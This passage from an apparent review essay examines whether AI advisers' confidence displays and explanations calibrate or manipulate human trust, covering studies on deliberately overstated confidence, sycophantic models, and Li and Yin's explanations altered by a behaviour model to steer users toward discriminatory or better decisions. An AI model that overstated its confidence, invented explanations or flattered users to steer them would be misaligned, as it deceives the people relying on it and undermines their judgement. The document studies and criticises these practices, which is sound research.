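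The search produced a large $\beta$, so the displayed confidence jumped well away from 50% as soon as the adviser favoured either answer. The 100-question example uses a $\beta$ of only 0.07, which makes its stretched display more sensitive to a loss of accuracy than the real one. Vodrahalli and colleagues also repeated the search on simulated advice that was 75% or 85% accurate instead of 79%, and the best distortion changed little. They took this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means that the amount of overstatement hardly depends on how accurate the adviser is. The display can weaken only if the honest confidence entered into the formula falls.

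The results from real participants do not establish selectivity either. The researchers recruited 50 Americans for each of the four tasks and randomly gave each person honest or overstated figures. The gains were largest on paintings and city photographs. In the British follow-up, the 5.2-point advantage combined 8.5 points on paintings with 1.7 on city photographs.

The advice also had its largest lead over people on these tasks. On paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people working alone 64%. On census records, the figures were 78% and 70%. By the formula $H + p(A-H)$ from the previous section, where $A$ is the accuracy of the advice, following it in an extra tenth of cases chosen at random would raise accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on paintings and 0.8 on census records. People could therefore have done better by following more advice, without getting better at choosing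 which advice to follow.

In an appendix, Vodrahalli and colleagues report a test of something close to the fixed display. 100 people judged paintings, each with one of four displays, including one that always placed the marker near the certain end of the scale. Adjusted for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the honest display, 28.5 with the stretched one and 29.1 with the constant one. Without the adjustment, the gains were 10.2, 12.8 and 11.2 points. Each group had only about 25 people, so small differences mean little, but the constant display, which gave no information about confidence, did about as well as the stretched one.

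Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead its users, so the truth test is not in dispute. They also assumed, without testing it, that people do not adapt to the display. They gave no feedback, so they could hardly have seen any adaptation. Li and Steyvers's participants did adapt when they had feedback. Because the stretched display keeps the figures in order, someone who learns that 97% means 90% and 80% means 70% has recovered the honest information, and the overstatement no longer affects them. Li and Steyvers conclude that designers might then tolerate more miscalibration. But if designers refitted the behaviour model to people who had learned to discount the figures, they would have a reason to inflate the figures further.

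### When false confidence lowers accuracy

Without feedback, most people do not notice when an AI's displayed confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had people identify which of three American cities a photograph showed, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice questions without feedback, only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised the mismatch, while most thought the displayed confidence was about right.

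Over the next 30 questions, overstated confidence lowered people's accuracy, contrary to what Vodrahalli and colleagues found. People with the overconfident AI adopted its advice more often than people with the honest one (70% against 57%), and their rate of adopting wrong advice rose from 28% to 41%. Honest confidence figures improved people's answers by 11.9 percentage points, overstated figures by 7.2 and understated figures by 6.5. Telling people about the miscalibration and giving them feedback during practice helped most of them notice it, but did not restore their accuracy.

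The AI's advantage over the people probably explains much of this difference. In the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the advice on city photographs was right 87.5% of the time, and people alone were right 70.7% of the time. In the study by Li and colleagues, the AI was right 70% of the time and people 65%. An improvement of 11.9 points would take those people to about 77%. Always following the AI would have gotten them only 70%, so they must have been fairly good at choosing when to follow it. Overstated confidence made them less selective, and the AI wasn't accurate enough to make up for it.

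In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) challenge Vodrahalli and colleagues. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered each puzzle once alone and again after seeing a scripted AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on ten puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people working alone had answered only about 26% correctly.

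Fregosi and colleagues called the AI's confidence calibrated when the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. This happened on eight puzzles, and they called the confidence on the other seven miscalibrated. People's accuracy rose by 20 points when the confidence was calibrated and by 2 when it was miscalibrated. With miscalibrated confidence, people were more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice, and much more likely to keep a wrong answer when the advice was right.

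This is weaker evidence against the stretched display than it seems. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so a single wrong answer with high confidence does not show that an adviser is miscalibrated. Fregosi and colleagues would classify as miscalibrated all five wrong answers that the perfectly calibrated adviser in the 100-question example gives at 90% confidence. Their miscalibrated puzzles also made wrong answers look more reliable than right ones, whereas the stretched display keeps the answers in the correct order. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap. The experiment mainly shows how much selectivity matters, because people followed the confidence label and lost nearly all the benefit of the advice when it was misleading.

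Participants also rated the usefulness of the advice on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, but calibrated advice averaged only slightly higher than miscalibrated advice (2.21 versus 2.09). If this holds for other advisers, training on users' ratings will reward confidence much more than calibration.

### True figures that suit the person

A designer can give people confidence figures that are both honest and helpful. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) examines why calibrated confidence often fails to help people and identifies a problem that designers can solve with true figures.

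Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's theory concerns decisions with two options, such as whether to treat a patient. The adviser states the probability that treatment will help, and the doctor has their own confidence that it will. The researchers assume that a rational doctor becomes no less willing to treat when either that probability or their own confidence rises. They prove that every decision rule that fits this assumption can fall short of the best possible results, even if the adviser is perfectly calibrated and treatment helps more often when the doctor is more confident.

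In a hypothetical example with 500 patients, the doctor is fairly confident that treatment will help 100 and doubtful about the other 400.

| | Adviser states 40% | Adviser states 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor doubtful | Treatment helps 65 of 200 | Treatment helps 130 of 200 |
| Doctor confident | Treatment helps 35 of 50 | Treatment helps 20 of 50 |

The adviser is perfectly calibrated, because treatment helps 100 of the 250 patients for whom it states a 40% chance of benefit and 150 of the 250 for whom it states 60%. A doctor who treats whenever the adviser states more than 50% makes the right choice for 300 of the 500 patients. The best possible rule gets 330 right, but when the doctor is confident, it requires treating at 40% and not at 60%, which would look absurd to anyone who takes the figures at face value. The best rule without this reversal gets 320 right.

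The trouble arises because the doctor knows things the adviser does not, perhaps from talking to the patient. The adviser's figure is accurate on average but not for the patients about whom this doctor is confident. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the two sets of confidence aligned if the outcome never becomes less likely when neither falls. They prove that alignment always allows a rational decision rule to reach the best result, and that small departures from alignment worsen the result only slightly.

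Multicalibration is one way to achieve alignment. Here it means making the adviser's figures accurate separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. In the made-up case, the adviser would show 32.5% or 65% when the doctor is doubtful, and 70% or 40% when the doctor is confident. A doctor who treats whenever the figure is above 50% now gets all 330 right. The adviser has adjusted its figures to the doctor's confidence, and every figure is accurate. To do this, the designer needs records of past cases with their outcomes, and the adviser needs the doctor's own confidence level before it answers.

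Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined data on the same four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. Alignment was best on city photographs, the only task on which people with advice did better than the AI alone. The researchers warn that comparing tasks cannot show whether better alignment would improve decisions on any one of them. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) partly addresses this with an online card game with adjustable alignment. Among 703 participants, better alignment went with better decisions, and multicalibration improved both. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment makes the best decision rule quicker to learn, and finds in data from two human studies that some misalignment need not cancel this benefit.

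Even when a person and an AI are each well calibrated, their combined answers may not be. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that common ways of merging a person's answers with an AI's predictions do not preserve the person's calibration, partly because the person gives a single answer that leaves out how sure they were. A system that assigns each question to either the person or the AI avoids this problem, but it has to identify which of them is better on which questions. They show that this is impossible when the person relies on information the system cannot observe. In those cases, accurate figures on the adviser's performance can help the person decide when to follow it, but only the person can make that decision well.

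### Longer explanations without better judgement

An adviser can also increase people's confidence without stating anything false about itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people in the United States to judge, from a language model's wording alone, how likely its answer was to be right. The answers covered exam questions and trivia and came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all old models now.

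In the study, people who read the models' ordinary explanations rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities did so 75% to 78% of the time, so the models had information about their own reliability that their wording did not convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and the certainty they expressed. The longest had a median of up to 115 words, and the shortest, which gave only an answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", had nine. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right from wrong, scoring 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest. Because the length of an explanation is not a claim about the adviser's accuracy, it cannot fail the truth test, but here it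 fails the selectivity test. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 people which suggests that stated confidence can have a similar effect. People who saw a language model's answer and its confidence appeared to become substantially surer of their own answers.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated matching the model's wording to its internal confidence by keeping only the responses in which a hesitant, moderate or certain phrase happened to fit the model's internal probability. In those responses, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they distinguished better between its right and wrong answers. Their own final answers to the exam questions did not improve, though. Most participants knew little about the subjects and chose the model's answer 82% of the time, so recognising a doubtful answer did not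 help them find a better one.

An argument's influence seems to depend more on its accuracy when the listener already knows something about the subject. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a language model was more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood only in conversations with people who were already confident of the right answer. With less confident people, or with a short written hint instead of a conversation, it was equally persuasive either way. An adviser's influence is therefore least likely to track its accuracy among the people who most need advice.

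### Decisions without an agreed right answer

All this evidence comes from questions with known answers. Benk and Sokol argue that many of the decisions people now bring to AI have no such answers. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a storm approaching. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. The advice was correct and the hiker relied on it, but this reveals little about whether the hiker decided well. The hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or call someone with more experience.

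Benk and Sokol borrow decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, people know the options and possible outcomes, and they know or could find out the probabilities. In a large-world problem, the options, outcomes or goals may be unclear, and more information may not settle them. Calibrating trust requires someone who can judge which advice was correct, a stable standard for judging it and a fixed set of options. Large-world problems may have none of these. The AI can also change the person's beliefs, preferences or goals, and so change the standard by which the person judges its advice.

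One reply is that researchers should define each decision more precisely, stating what every outcome is worth and what an ideal decision-maker would do. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only after the difficult part, which is deciding what matters and what the options are. They admit that judging the process instead of the outcome has its own problem, since most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. They object only to the field's use of trust calibration on problems it doesn't suit.

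The objection weakens the selectivity test most, because researchers can't count how often people followed the right advice if nobody knows which advice was right. But large-world decisions usually contain some small-world questions. Someone deciding whether to refinance a mortgage can't know where they will want to live in ten years, but questions about the fees and the monthly payment have right answers. Researchers can check whether the person relies on the adviser more when it gets those answers right.

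Researchers can apply the sensitivity test without knowing the best decision. They could give the adviser last year's interest rates, or make it argue for a loan chosen at random. If people followed this advice as readily as before, the adviser's influence would not depend on the quality of its advice. The truth test also works without knowing the best decision, because an adviser's claim to have compared 40 loans is true or false regardless of which loan is best.

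The selectivity test is harder to apply when an adviser changes someone's goals. Suppose the mortgage adviser persuades a homeowner to care about low monthly payments instead of the total cost, then recommends a loan with low payments. By the homeowner's new standard, the advice is right and the homeowner was right to follow it, so the adviser passes the test by changing the standard. Judging the advice by the homeowner's original goals would expose this, but people often work out what they want while making a decision, and a good adviser helps them do it. Scoring the advice by both the earlier and the later goals would at least reveal the change, though someone would still have to judge whether it was legitimate.

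### True statements chosen for their effect

The truth test also has a gap, because an adviser can mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them. Suppose that after the faulty update in the 100-question example, the adviser stops showing a current figure for the damaged half and instead says that it got 90% of such questions right in its last formal test. This is true but omits its current estimate of 60%. Someone who has learned to follow advice only when the figure is above 75% would follow it in the damaged half and ignore it in the other. They would follow 30 of the adviser's 65 right answers (46%) and 20 of its 35 wrong ones (57%), and get 67.5 questions right in total, fewer than they would get alone.

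This case fails the selectivity test because the person relies more on wrong advice than on right advice. It also fails the sensitivity test because the statement would be the same however far the adviser's accuracy fell.

Neither detects an adviser that chooses which facts to mention according to how accurate it is. Before the update, it could tell the unpractised sceptic about its past successes whenever it is likely to be right and about its past mistakes whenever it is not. If that made the sceptic follow its advice only in the strong half, the sceptic would get 82.5 answers right. After the update, the adviser would mention its mistakes in both halves, and the sceptic would safely ignore it. Every statement would be true, and the influence would follow accuracy as closely as it does with honest figures after practice.

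A stricter truth test would require the person to form an accurate belief about the adviser and keep it after learning what the adviser left out. The old test result fails this test, because the sceptic would abandon the belief on learning about the update. The stretched display also fails. It brings the unpractised sceptic's belief closer to the truth, but that belief rests on a figure the sceptic would discount on learning how the designer produced it. The adviser that selects its facts to match its accuracy might still pass, if the sceptic saw the full record and came to the same view of when to follow it.

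Failing these tests is therefore more informative than passing them. If an influence works just as well when the adviser is guessing, the adviser's accuracy cannot justify it. But an adviser can pass all three tests and still choose every sentence for its effect on a particular person. If that is manipulation, it must be wrong because of how the sentences influence that person.

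## Whether the influence exploits a bias or corrects for one

An adviser that mentions its past successes only when it is likely to be right can pass every accuracy test while choosing each sentence for its effect. Whether that is manipulation depends on how the influence works on the person. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most of their answers treat manipulation as bypassing a person's reason, tricking them or pressuring them.

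The clearest case of bypassing reason would be subliminal advertising, if it worked as well as people imagine. But if only influences like that count as manipulation, almost nothing an AI adviser does qualifies, because the person still thinks about the advice. Counting every non-rational influence is too broad, since it would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Some philosophers focus instead on whether the influence is hidden, and others on whether it makes the person's reasoning worse. Massimo Renzo, for example, thinks a manipulator deliberately interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. In the 100-question example, the stretched display has the second effect on the sceptic, who is right to follow the advice in the strong half but does so because of a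 false figure of 97%.

Trickery can involve more than creating false beliefs. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards, and that manipulators try to make them fall short. Attention can also go wrong when someone dwells on a matter that has little bearing on the choice. An adviser could therefore trick people without stating anything false. The stretched display is hard to classify on this account because it gives the sceptic a false belief about the adviser's own estimate but a more accurate belief about how often the adviser is right.

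Pressure includes nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail, which often involve no trickery. In a standard example, a doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes the drug because refusing would be awkward. A chatbot that sounded hurt when people ignored its advice would create the same kind of pressure, but a confidence figure doesn't. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way, so an influence can be manipulative because of either trickery or pressure.

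Many of these definitions assume a manipulator with intentions, which a trained system may not have. Michael Klenk's definition fits such systems better. He thinks manipulation means influencing someone while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to them. Training a system on a team reward disregards this, because the reward doesn't depend on how the system changed the person's reliance. On Klenk's view, designers who train an adviser this way could be responsible for manipulation they never intended.

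### When a nudge gives people evidence

Critics object that nudges exploit mental shortcuts instead of giving people reasons. Levy (2017), in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, argues that this objection doesn't apply to "nudges to reason", which change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence.

Levy's main example is the choice of who corrects a false belief. He cites research by Berinsky in which corrections to myths about Obamacare, the US health care reform, worked on both liberals and conservatives when they came from Republicans, who could be expected to dislike what they were saying. A correction contains the same facts whoever states it, so choosing a Republican to state it looks like exploiting a bias.

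Levy replies that people are right to care about the source. Nobody can check everything, so people have to learn from others. They judge a source by whether it has been right before, whether it wishes them well and whether it is speaking against its own interests, all of which are relevant to whether it is telling the truth. In Levy's view, a mental process is part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation, even if people are unaware of it. A nudge that works through such a process appeals to reason much as an argument does. *Nudges in a post-truth world* defends only some nudges this way, but *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* extends the defence to well-designed nudges in general.

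Some mental processes may have evolved to raise many false alarms because missing a real danger was so harmful. Levy's defence of nudges in *Nudges to reason* (2017) would not cover a nudge that triggered one of these processes, even if it led someone to the truth on a particular occasion. Levy also accepts that people can use the nudges he does defend to deceive. He answers that people can use arguments to deceive too, so this is no special objection to nudges.

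The defence works only if the cue is genuine. A Republican's correction is good evidence because a Republican would be unlikely to offer it if it were false. If someone had secretly paid for the correction, listeners would respond in the same way, but the speaker's party would no longer be a reason to believe it. AI advisers make this problem much more common. A person's long, fluent explanation may be a sign of knowledge, and a warm tone may be a sign of goodwill, but a language model can produce both whether or not it knows the answer. A designer who uses fluency to increase reliance may be appealing to normal human reasoning but giving it false evidence.

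### Using, offsetting and reducing a bias

An adviser can use a person's bias, offset it with a second bias, or reduce it. All three approaches can produce the same decisions on a given day, but their effects differ when the person or the adviser changes.

Sycophancy exploits our bias in favour of those who agree with us. Agreement from a friend with independent judgement is some evidence that you are right. People still respond to agreement from a model that affirms everyone, though it provides no such evidence. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, people who received advice from a sycophantic model about a conflict with someone else trusted it more, rated its responses more highly and said they were more likely to return to it, but they were less willing to repair the conflict.

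One possible reason, from an exploratory analysis, is that the sycophantic model's responses were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. By Noggle's standard for attention, this omission could be a form of trickery even if every sentence was true. The paper also argues that anyone can be susceptible, not just vulnerable people or those who know little about technology. Its measures of trust show that agreement can raise trust without any improvement in the adviser's accuracy. They do not show how often people followed wrong advice, and a personal conflict rarely has an answer that researchers could mark as right.

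The stretched display offsets the sceptic's distrust with an overstatement of about the right size, while practice with feedback reduces the distrust itself. Both lead to 82.5 right answers for the sceptic, but an offset helps only people who have the bias it was designed for. Li and Steyvers's equation can show how the same two displays would affect people with different baseline trust, $b$, if sensitivity to the stated figure stays at $w=1$.

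| Person | Baseline trust $b$ | Right answers with honest display | Right answers with stretched display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sceptic | −1.85 | 75 | 82.5 |
| Someone mildly distrustful | −0.7 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Someone who takes the figures at face value | 0 | 82.5 | 80 |
| Someone who treats a stated 50% as about 65% | 0.6 | 80 | 80 |

The stretched display helps the sceptic, makes no difference to the mildly distrustful person and harms the person who reads the figures correctly. The last person trusts too much and would need understated figures. Showing 80% in the strong half and 60% in the weak half would raise this person's score to 82.5 right answers.

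To offset biases well, a designer needs a model of each person and has to keep updating it, because people's biases change with experience. Feedback doesn't require such a model, because the same honest figures can raise trust that is too low and lower trust that is too high.

### Explanations chosen to produce a decision

A designer with a model of how people respond can use it to choose explanations as well as confidence figures. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested the effects of doing this for harmful and for helpful aims.

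Their explanations were scores showing how much each feature of a case contributed to the AI's recommendation. If the AI predicted that someone had a high income, for example, their education might count in favour of that prediction and their short working hours against it. LIME and SHAP, two standard methods, estimate these scores from the AI's actual predictions.

The researchers collected responses from 272 people in the United States. Each person did five practice cases with feedback, then made 15 decisions, each after seeing the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The researchers randomly hid or amplified scores in some explanations to learn more about how people react to changes. They then trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation.

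Next, the researchers chose the decision they wanted people to make, $\hat y$, and searched for an explanation $e'$ that would lead people to it. The search approximately solved

$$\min_{e'} L\big(H(x,y^m,e'),\hat y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i e'_i\Big)=\operatorname{sign}(y^m)$$

Here $x$ is the case and $y^m$ is the AI's recommendation, written as 1 or −1. $H$ is the human behaviour model, and $L$ is larger when $H$ predicts that people are less likely to make the chosen decision. The condition on the right requires the scores to add up in favour of the AI's recommendation, so the explanation never openly contradicts the advice.

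The search started from random scores and had no access to the AI whose reasoning the explanation was supposed to describe. So it could give a feature a high score because of how that score affected people, even if the feature had hardly mattered to the AI.

In Li and Yin's four tasks, participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased and whether a text was toxic. The last three columns below show how many people tested each kind of explanation.

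| Task | AI accuracy | People used to train behaviour model | Behaviour model accuracy | LIME or SHAP | Altered for unfair decisions | Altered for better decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 76% | 78 | 74% | 151 | 82 | 77 |
| Reoffending | 62% | 80 | 79% | 160 | 92 | 84 |
| Biased text | 79% | 72 | 65% | 119 | 71 | 69 |
| Toxic text | 86% | 42 | 76% | 173 | 65 | 46 |

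For the harmful aim, the researchers chose target decisions that discriminated between groups. They tried to make participants judge that men had high incomes and women did not, and that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They also tried to make participants label Democratic-leaning passages biased and Republican-leaning ones unbiased, and label passages targeting white people toxic and those targeting Black people harmless.

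The researchers measured unfairness as the gaps between groups in false-positive and false-negative rates. The altered explanations significantly widened the false-positive gap on the income and reoffending tasks and the false-negative gap on the biased-text task. On the toxic-text task, the increase in the false-positive gap was only marginally significant. All participants on a task saw the same AI predictions for the same cases, and the analysis adjusted for the unfairness of those predictions, so the explanations probably caused the wider gaps.

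When the aim was to help, explanations were chosen to lead people to the answers given by a method that combines a person's independent decision with the AI's prediction. This method generally did better than the person or the AI alone. The chosen explanations significantly improved people's accuracy on the income, reoffending and biased-text tasks. They made no significant difference on the toxic-text task, perhaps because people were already more than 80% accurate with ordinary explanations.

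Participants rated the altered explanations about the same as the real ones, with no significant differences in perceived transparency, usefulness, comprehensibility, satisfaction, trust in the AI or agreement with the participant's own reasoning. This was true whichever aim the researchers had pursued in altering them. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything wrong with altered explanations. That goes a little beyond the ratings, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation and couldn't compare the two. Someone could also find an explanation suspicious and still rate it as easy to understand. But a developer who monitored only users' ratings would have had no warning that anyone had altered the explanations.

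The experiments are evidence that small datasets and fairly crude models can be enough to change people's decisions. The behaviour model for biased text was built on data from 72 people and correctly predicted only 65% of decisions, compared with about 50% by chance. The explanations based on it still changed people's decisions in both directions.

### Whether a good aim excuses the means

The two versions used the same behaviour model and the same search, and differed only in their target. If manipulation were wrong only when it harmed someone, the helpful version would be unobjectionable. Few philosophers hold this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People who object to a nudge as manipulative usually still object after learning that it benefits the people it influences.

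A more plausible view is that manipulation is usually wrong to some extent, but something more important can outweigh the wrong. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping her resolution. The friend may have done the right thing overall, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulation, if possible.

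Li and Yin's system had to calculate a better answer before it could choose an explanation, so a designer could openly show people that answer and explain where it came from. Instead, when the better answer contradicted the AI's recommendation, the system kept showing the recommendation and searched for supporting reasons that people would find unconvincing. Participants were meant to reject the advice without being told that the system had calculated it was probably wrong. Li and Yin compared the altered explanations with LIME and SHAP, not with openly showing the better answer, so their results do not show that the deception was necessary.

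The best argument for altering the explanation is that people might ignore the honest answer, as the sceptic ignores an honest 90%. This argument is strongest in an emergency, where a mistake would be terrible and there is no time to teach anyone. It is much weaker for an adviser that people use every day, because they have time to practise with it and every invented explanation gives them a false idea of how it works.

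The fact that every explanation influences people somehow also doesn't justify choosing scores only for their effect, even if the effect is helpful. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a man on a crowded subway train, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers but isn't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival is late for the interview. LIME and SHAP scores can mislead people too, but they are at least attempts to describe the AI's predictions, and their imperfections don't justify replacing them with scores that aren't.

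Some philosophers are more permissive. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices and is often benign, so when it is wrong, the reason has little to do with autonomy. Shlomo Cohen doesn't think manipulation is even typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. But even on Gibert's view, someone who asks why an AI recommended something and gets invented reasons could plausibly complain of deception.

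Judging the influence by its aim alone is also a practical problem because people using the system cannot see the target. In the experiments, they gave similar ratings to explanations that made them fairly accurate and explanations that made them unfair. A rule allowing explanations to be altered for good ends would therefore rely entirely on the honesty and competence of whoever chose the target. Li and Yin call for better protection of the data from people's interactions with AI, since others could use it to build the same kind of behaviour model.

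### Slowing people down and giving them the other side

Designers can also respond to a person's bias by giving them more to consider or more time to think. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason tested interventions that depended on how much a person trusted the AI. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems, answering each one before and after seeing the AI's advice. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

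When the doctors' trust was very high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When their trust was very low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The study used selective reliance cues, which appear only when a person's reliance seems likely to go wrong. When trust was below 5, participants saw a short explanation supporting the AI's answer. When trust was above 8, they saw a counter-explanation that gave one or two reasons the answer might be wrong. Each experimental group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

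Srinivasan and Thomason measured inappropriate reliance by adding the rates of overreliance and underreliance when the person's first answer differed from the AI's. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced this total by 9% to 38%, depending on the task and the AI, and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced the total by 19% to 36% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. The counter-explanations helped less when the researchers counted every disagreement with the AI, including those at moderate trust.

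Showing the same cues all the time was less effective. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate than no explanations did. Constant counter-explanations made laypeople with an overconfident AI do worse when their trust was high. The researchers suspect that people who always saw supporting explanations saw too many misleading ones and stopped trusting them, and that people who always saw counter-explanations stopped examining them closely.

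Most of these experiments used a simulated AI, but a smaller test with Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B had similar results. The model gave an explanation supporting its answer when trust was low and, where it could, an argument for the other answer when trust was high. When trust was low or high, people made the right final decision 67.8% of the time with these explanations and arguments, compared with 58.4% without them. Underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%.

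These results do not rule out manipulation, because the person's trust determined which side of the argument they saw. Choosing explanations this way is closer to offsetting a bias than to reducing it. In the main experiments, another language model had written a supporting explanation for every possible answer, so a distrustful person received reasons to accept the AI's answer even when it was wrong, and a trusting person received reasons to doubt it even when it was right.

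High trust isn't always a bias, either. The simulated AI with calibrated confidence was right 71% of the time. Working alone, the laypeople were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%, so extremely high trust in the AI was hard to justify. If the AI had been right 99% of the time, the same trust would have been reasonable and a counter-explanation could have caused underreliance. Srinivasan and Thomason accept this and suggest comparing people's trust with the AI's real capability. An adviser could also consider its confidence on each question. In the 100-question example, someone who follows all the advice needs reasons for doubt only in the weak half.

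The one-sided explanations are easier to defend than Li and Yin's altered scores. The explanations address the question itself, so a doctor can compare a counter-explanation with the patient's symptoms. By Levy's standard, this appeals to the doctor's reasoning, provided the reasons are genuine. But the doctor can't see why the adviser is showing only this side of the argument. A doctor who knew that the adviser argued for its own advice whenever their trust fell might treat its arguments more like a sales pitch.

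Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling people that the AI is modelling their trust. A designer could also show the arguments on both sides together, which would remove most of the objection. The main experiments did not test this, because the groups that always saw explanations saw only one side. Showing both might work less well if people skim long texts, but they would at least know the adviser's arguments against its own answer.

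A forced pause is less open to objection because it doesn't argue for either answer. It is a cognitive forcing function, like making people answer before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that these functions can reduce overreliance. *Adjust for Trust* extends that work by adding a pause only when trust is high. After seeing the AI's answer to a science question, people with trust above 8 had to wait ten seconds before making any final decision. The pause reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy.

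When trust was low, the researchers also tried showing the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the answer appeared. The message was false, because the AI did no additional reasoning. It relied on people's assumption that a slower answer is a more considered one, whereas the honest pause, which was just as long, gave them time to consider the advice. The false message did little to improve their decisions.

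Removing an intervention can show whether it reduced a bias or only offset it. If people have learned to examine the advice more carefully, they should keep doing so, at least for a while. If their old mistakes return at once, the intervention was only compensating for the bias. *Adjust for Trust* compares decisions made with and without the cues, so it does not answer this question. A pause that people need every time could still be legitimate, as a checklist is, but an adviser that must continually supply one-sided arguments keeps control over which reasons people see.

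The cues also depended on people reporting their trust after every problem, which few would do in ordinary use. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's earlier decisions and the AI's performance, their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with what people reported. None of their methods was good at identifying moments of very high or very low trust. An adviser that relied on such estimates would sometimes give supporting arguments to someone who already trusted it too much, making overreliance more likely. A mistimed pause would usually delay the person by only ten seconds.

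## Whether the person can still check the advice

Another way to tell calibration from manipulation is to ask whether the influence leaves the person able to check the advice against evidence that does not depend on the adviser's assurance. A doctor who gets only one side of an argument can still compare it with the patient's symptoms, which protects the doctor from a badly chosen argument, whatever the designer intended.

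Suppose an adviser tells a homeowner that a new mortgage will cost $1,840 a month, and recommends taking it now because interest rates are about to rise. The homeowner can check the monthly payment by putting the loan's terms into a calculator. They can check the adviser's track record if someone has recorded how often its earlier advice was right. They can also check the reasons, by looking up interest rate forecasts and asking whether a rise would make this loan the better choice. But users can seldom find out whether those reasons actually produced the recommendation. The people who failed to notice Li and Yin's altered explanations could not see how the AI had reached its predictions.

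Being able to check the answer itself is worth the most. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, can tell from the AI's explanations exactly when it is right. Avery accepts those answers, works out the rest alone and reaches 82%. In general, someone who can recognise every right answer is right with probability

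$$A + (1-A)H$$

where $A$ is the adviser's accuracy and $H$ is the person's own accuracy on the questions the adviser gets wrong. In the 100-question example, this gives 95 right answers if the person is still 75% accurate on those questions. Confidence figures alone could support no more than 82.5. Someone who checks all 100 answers gets 95 with the honest, stretched and fixed displays alike, because the figure no longer decides anything.

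### Mazes and risk scores

Most explanations do not offer a check like Avery's. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Their clearest example is a maze, where the AI reports whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit and, if it claims that one does, draws it. Finding a path may mean searching the whole maze, but checking one only means following the line. People can discard the AI's mistakes and solve only those mazes themselves, so a person and an AI together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution probably takes exponentially long but checking one is quick.

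Small changes to the task can remove the benefit. If a drawn path runs through a wall, the AI made a mistake, but the maze may still have a solution. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them hardly helps, because the person still has to find paths to the other two. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest path to each exit would make the explanation useful again.

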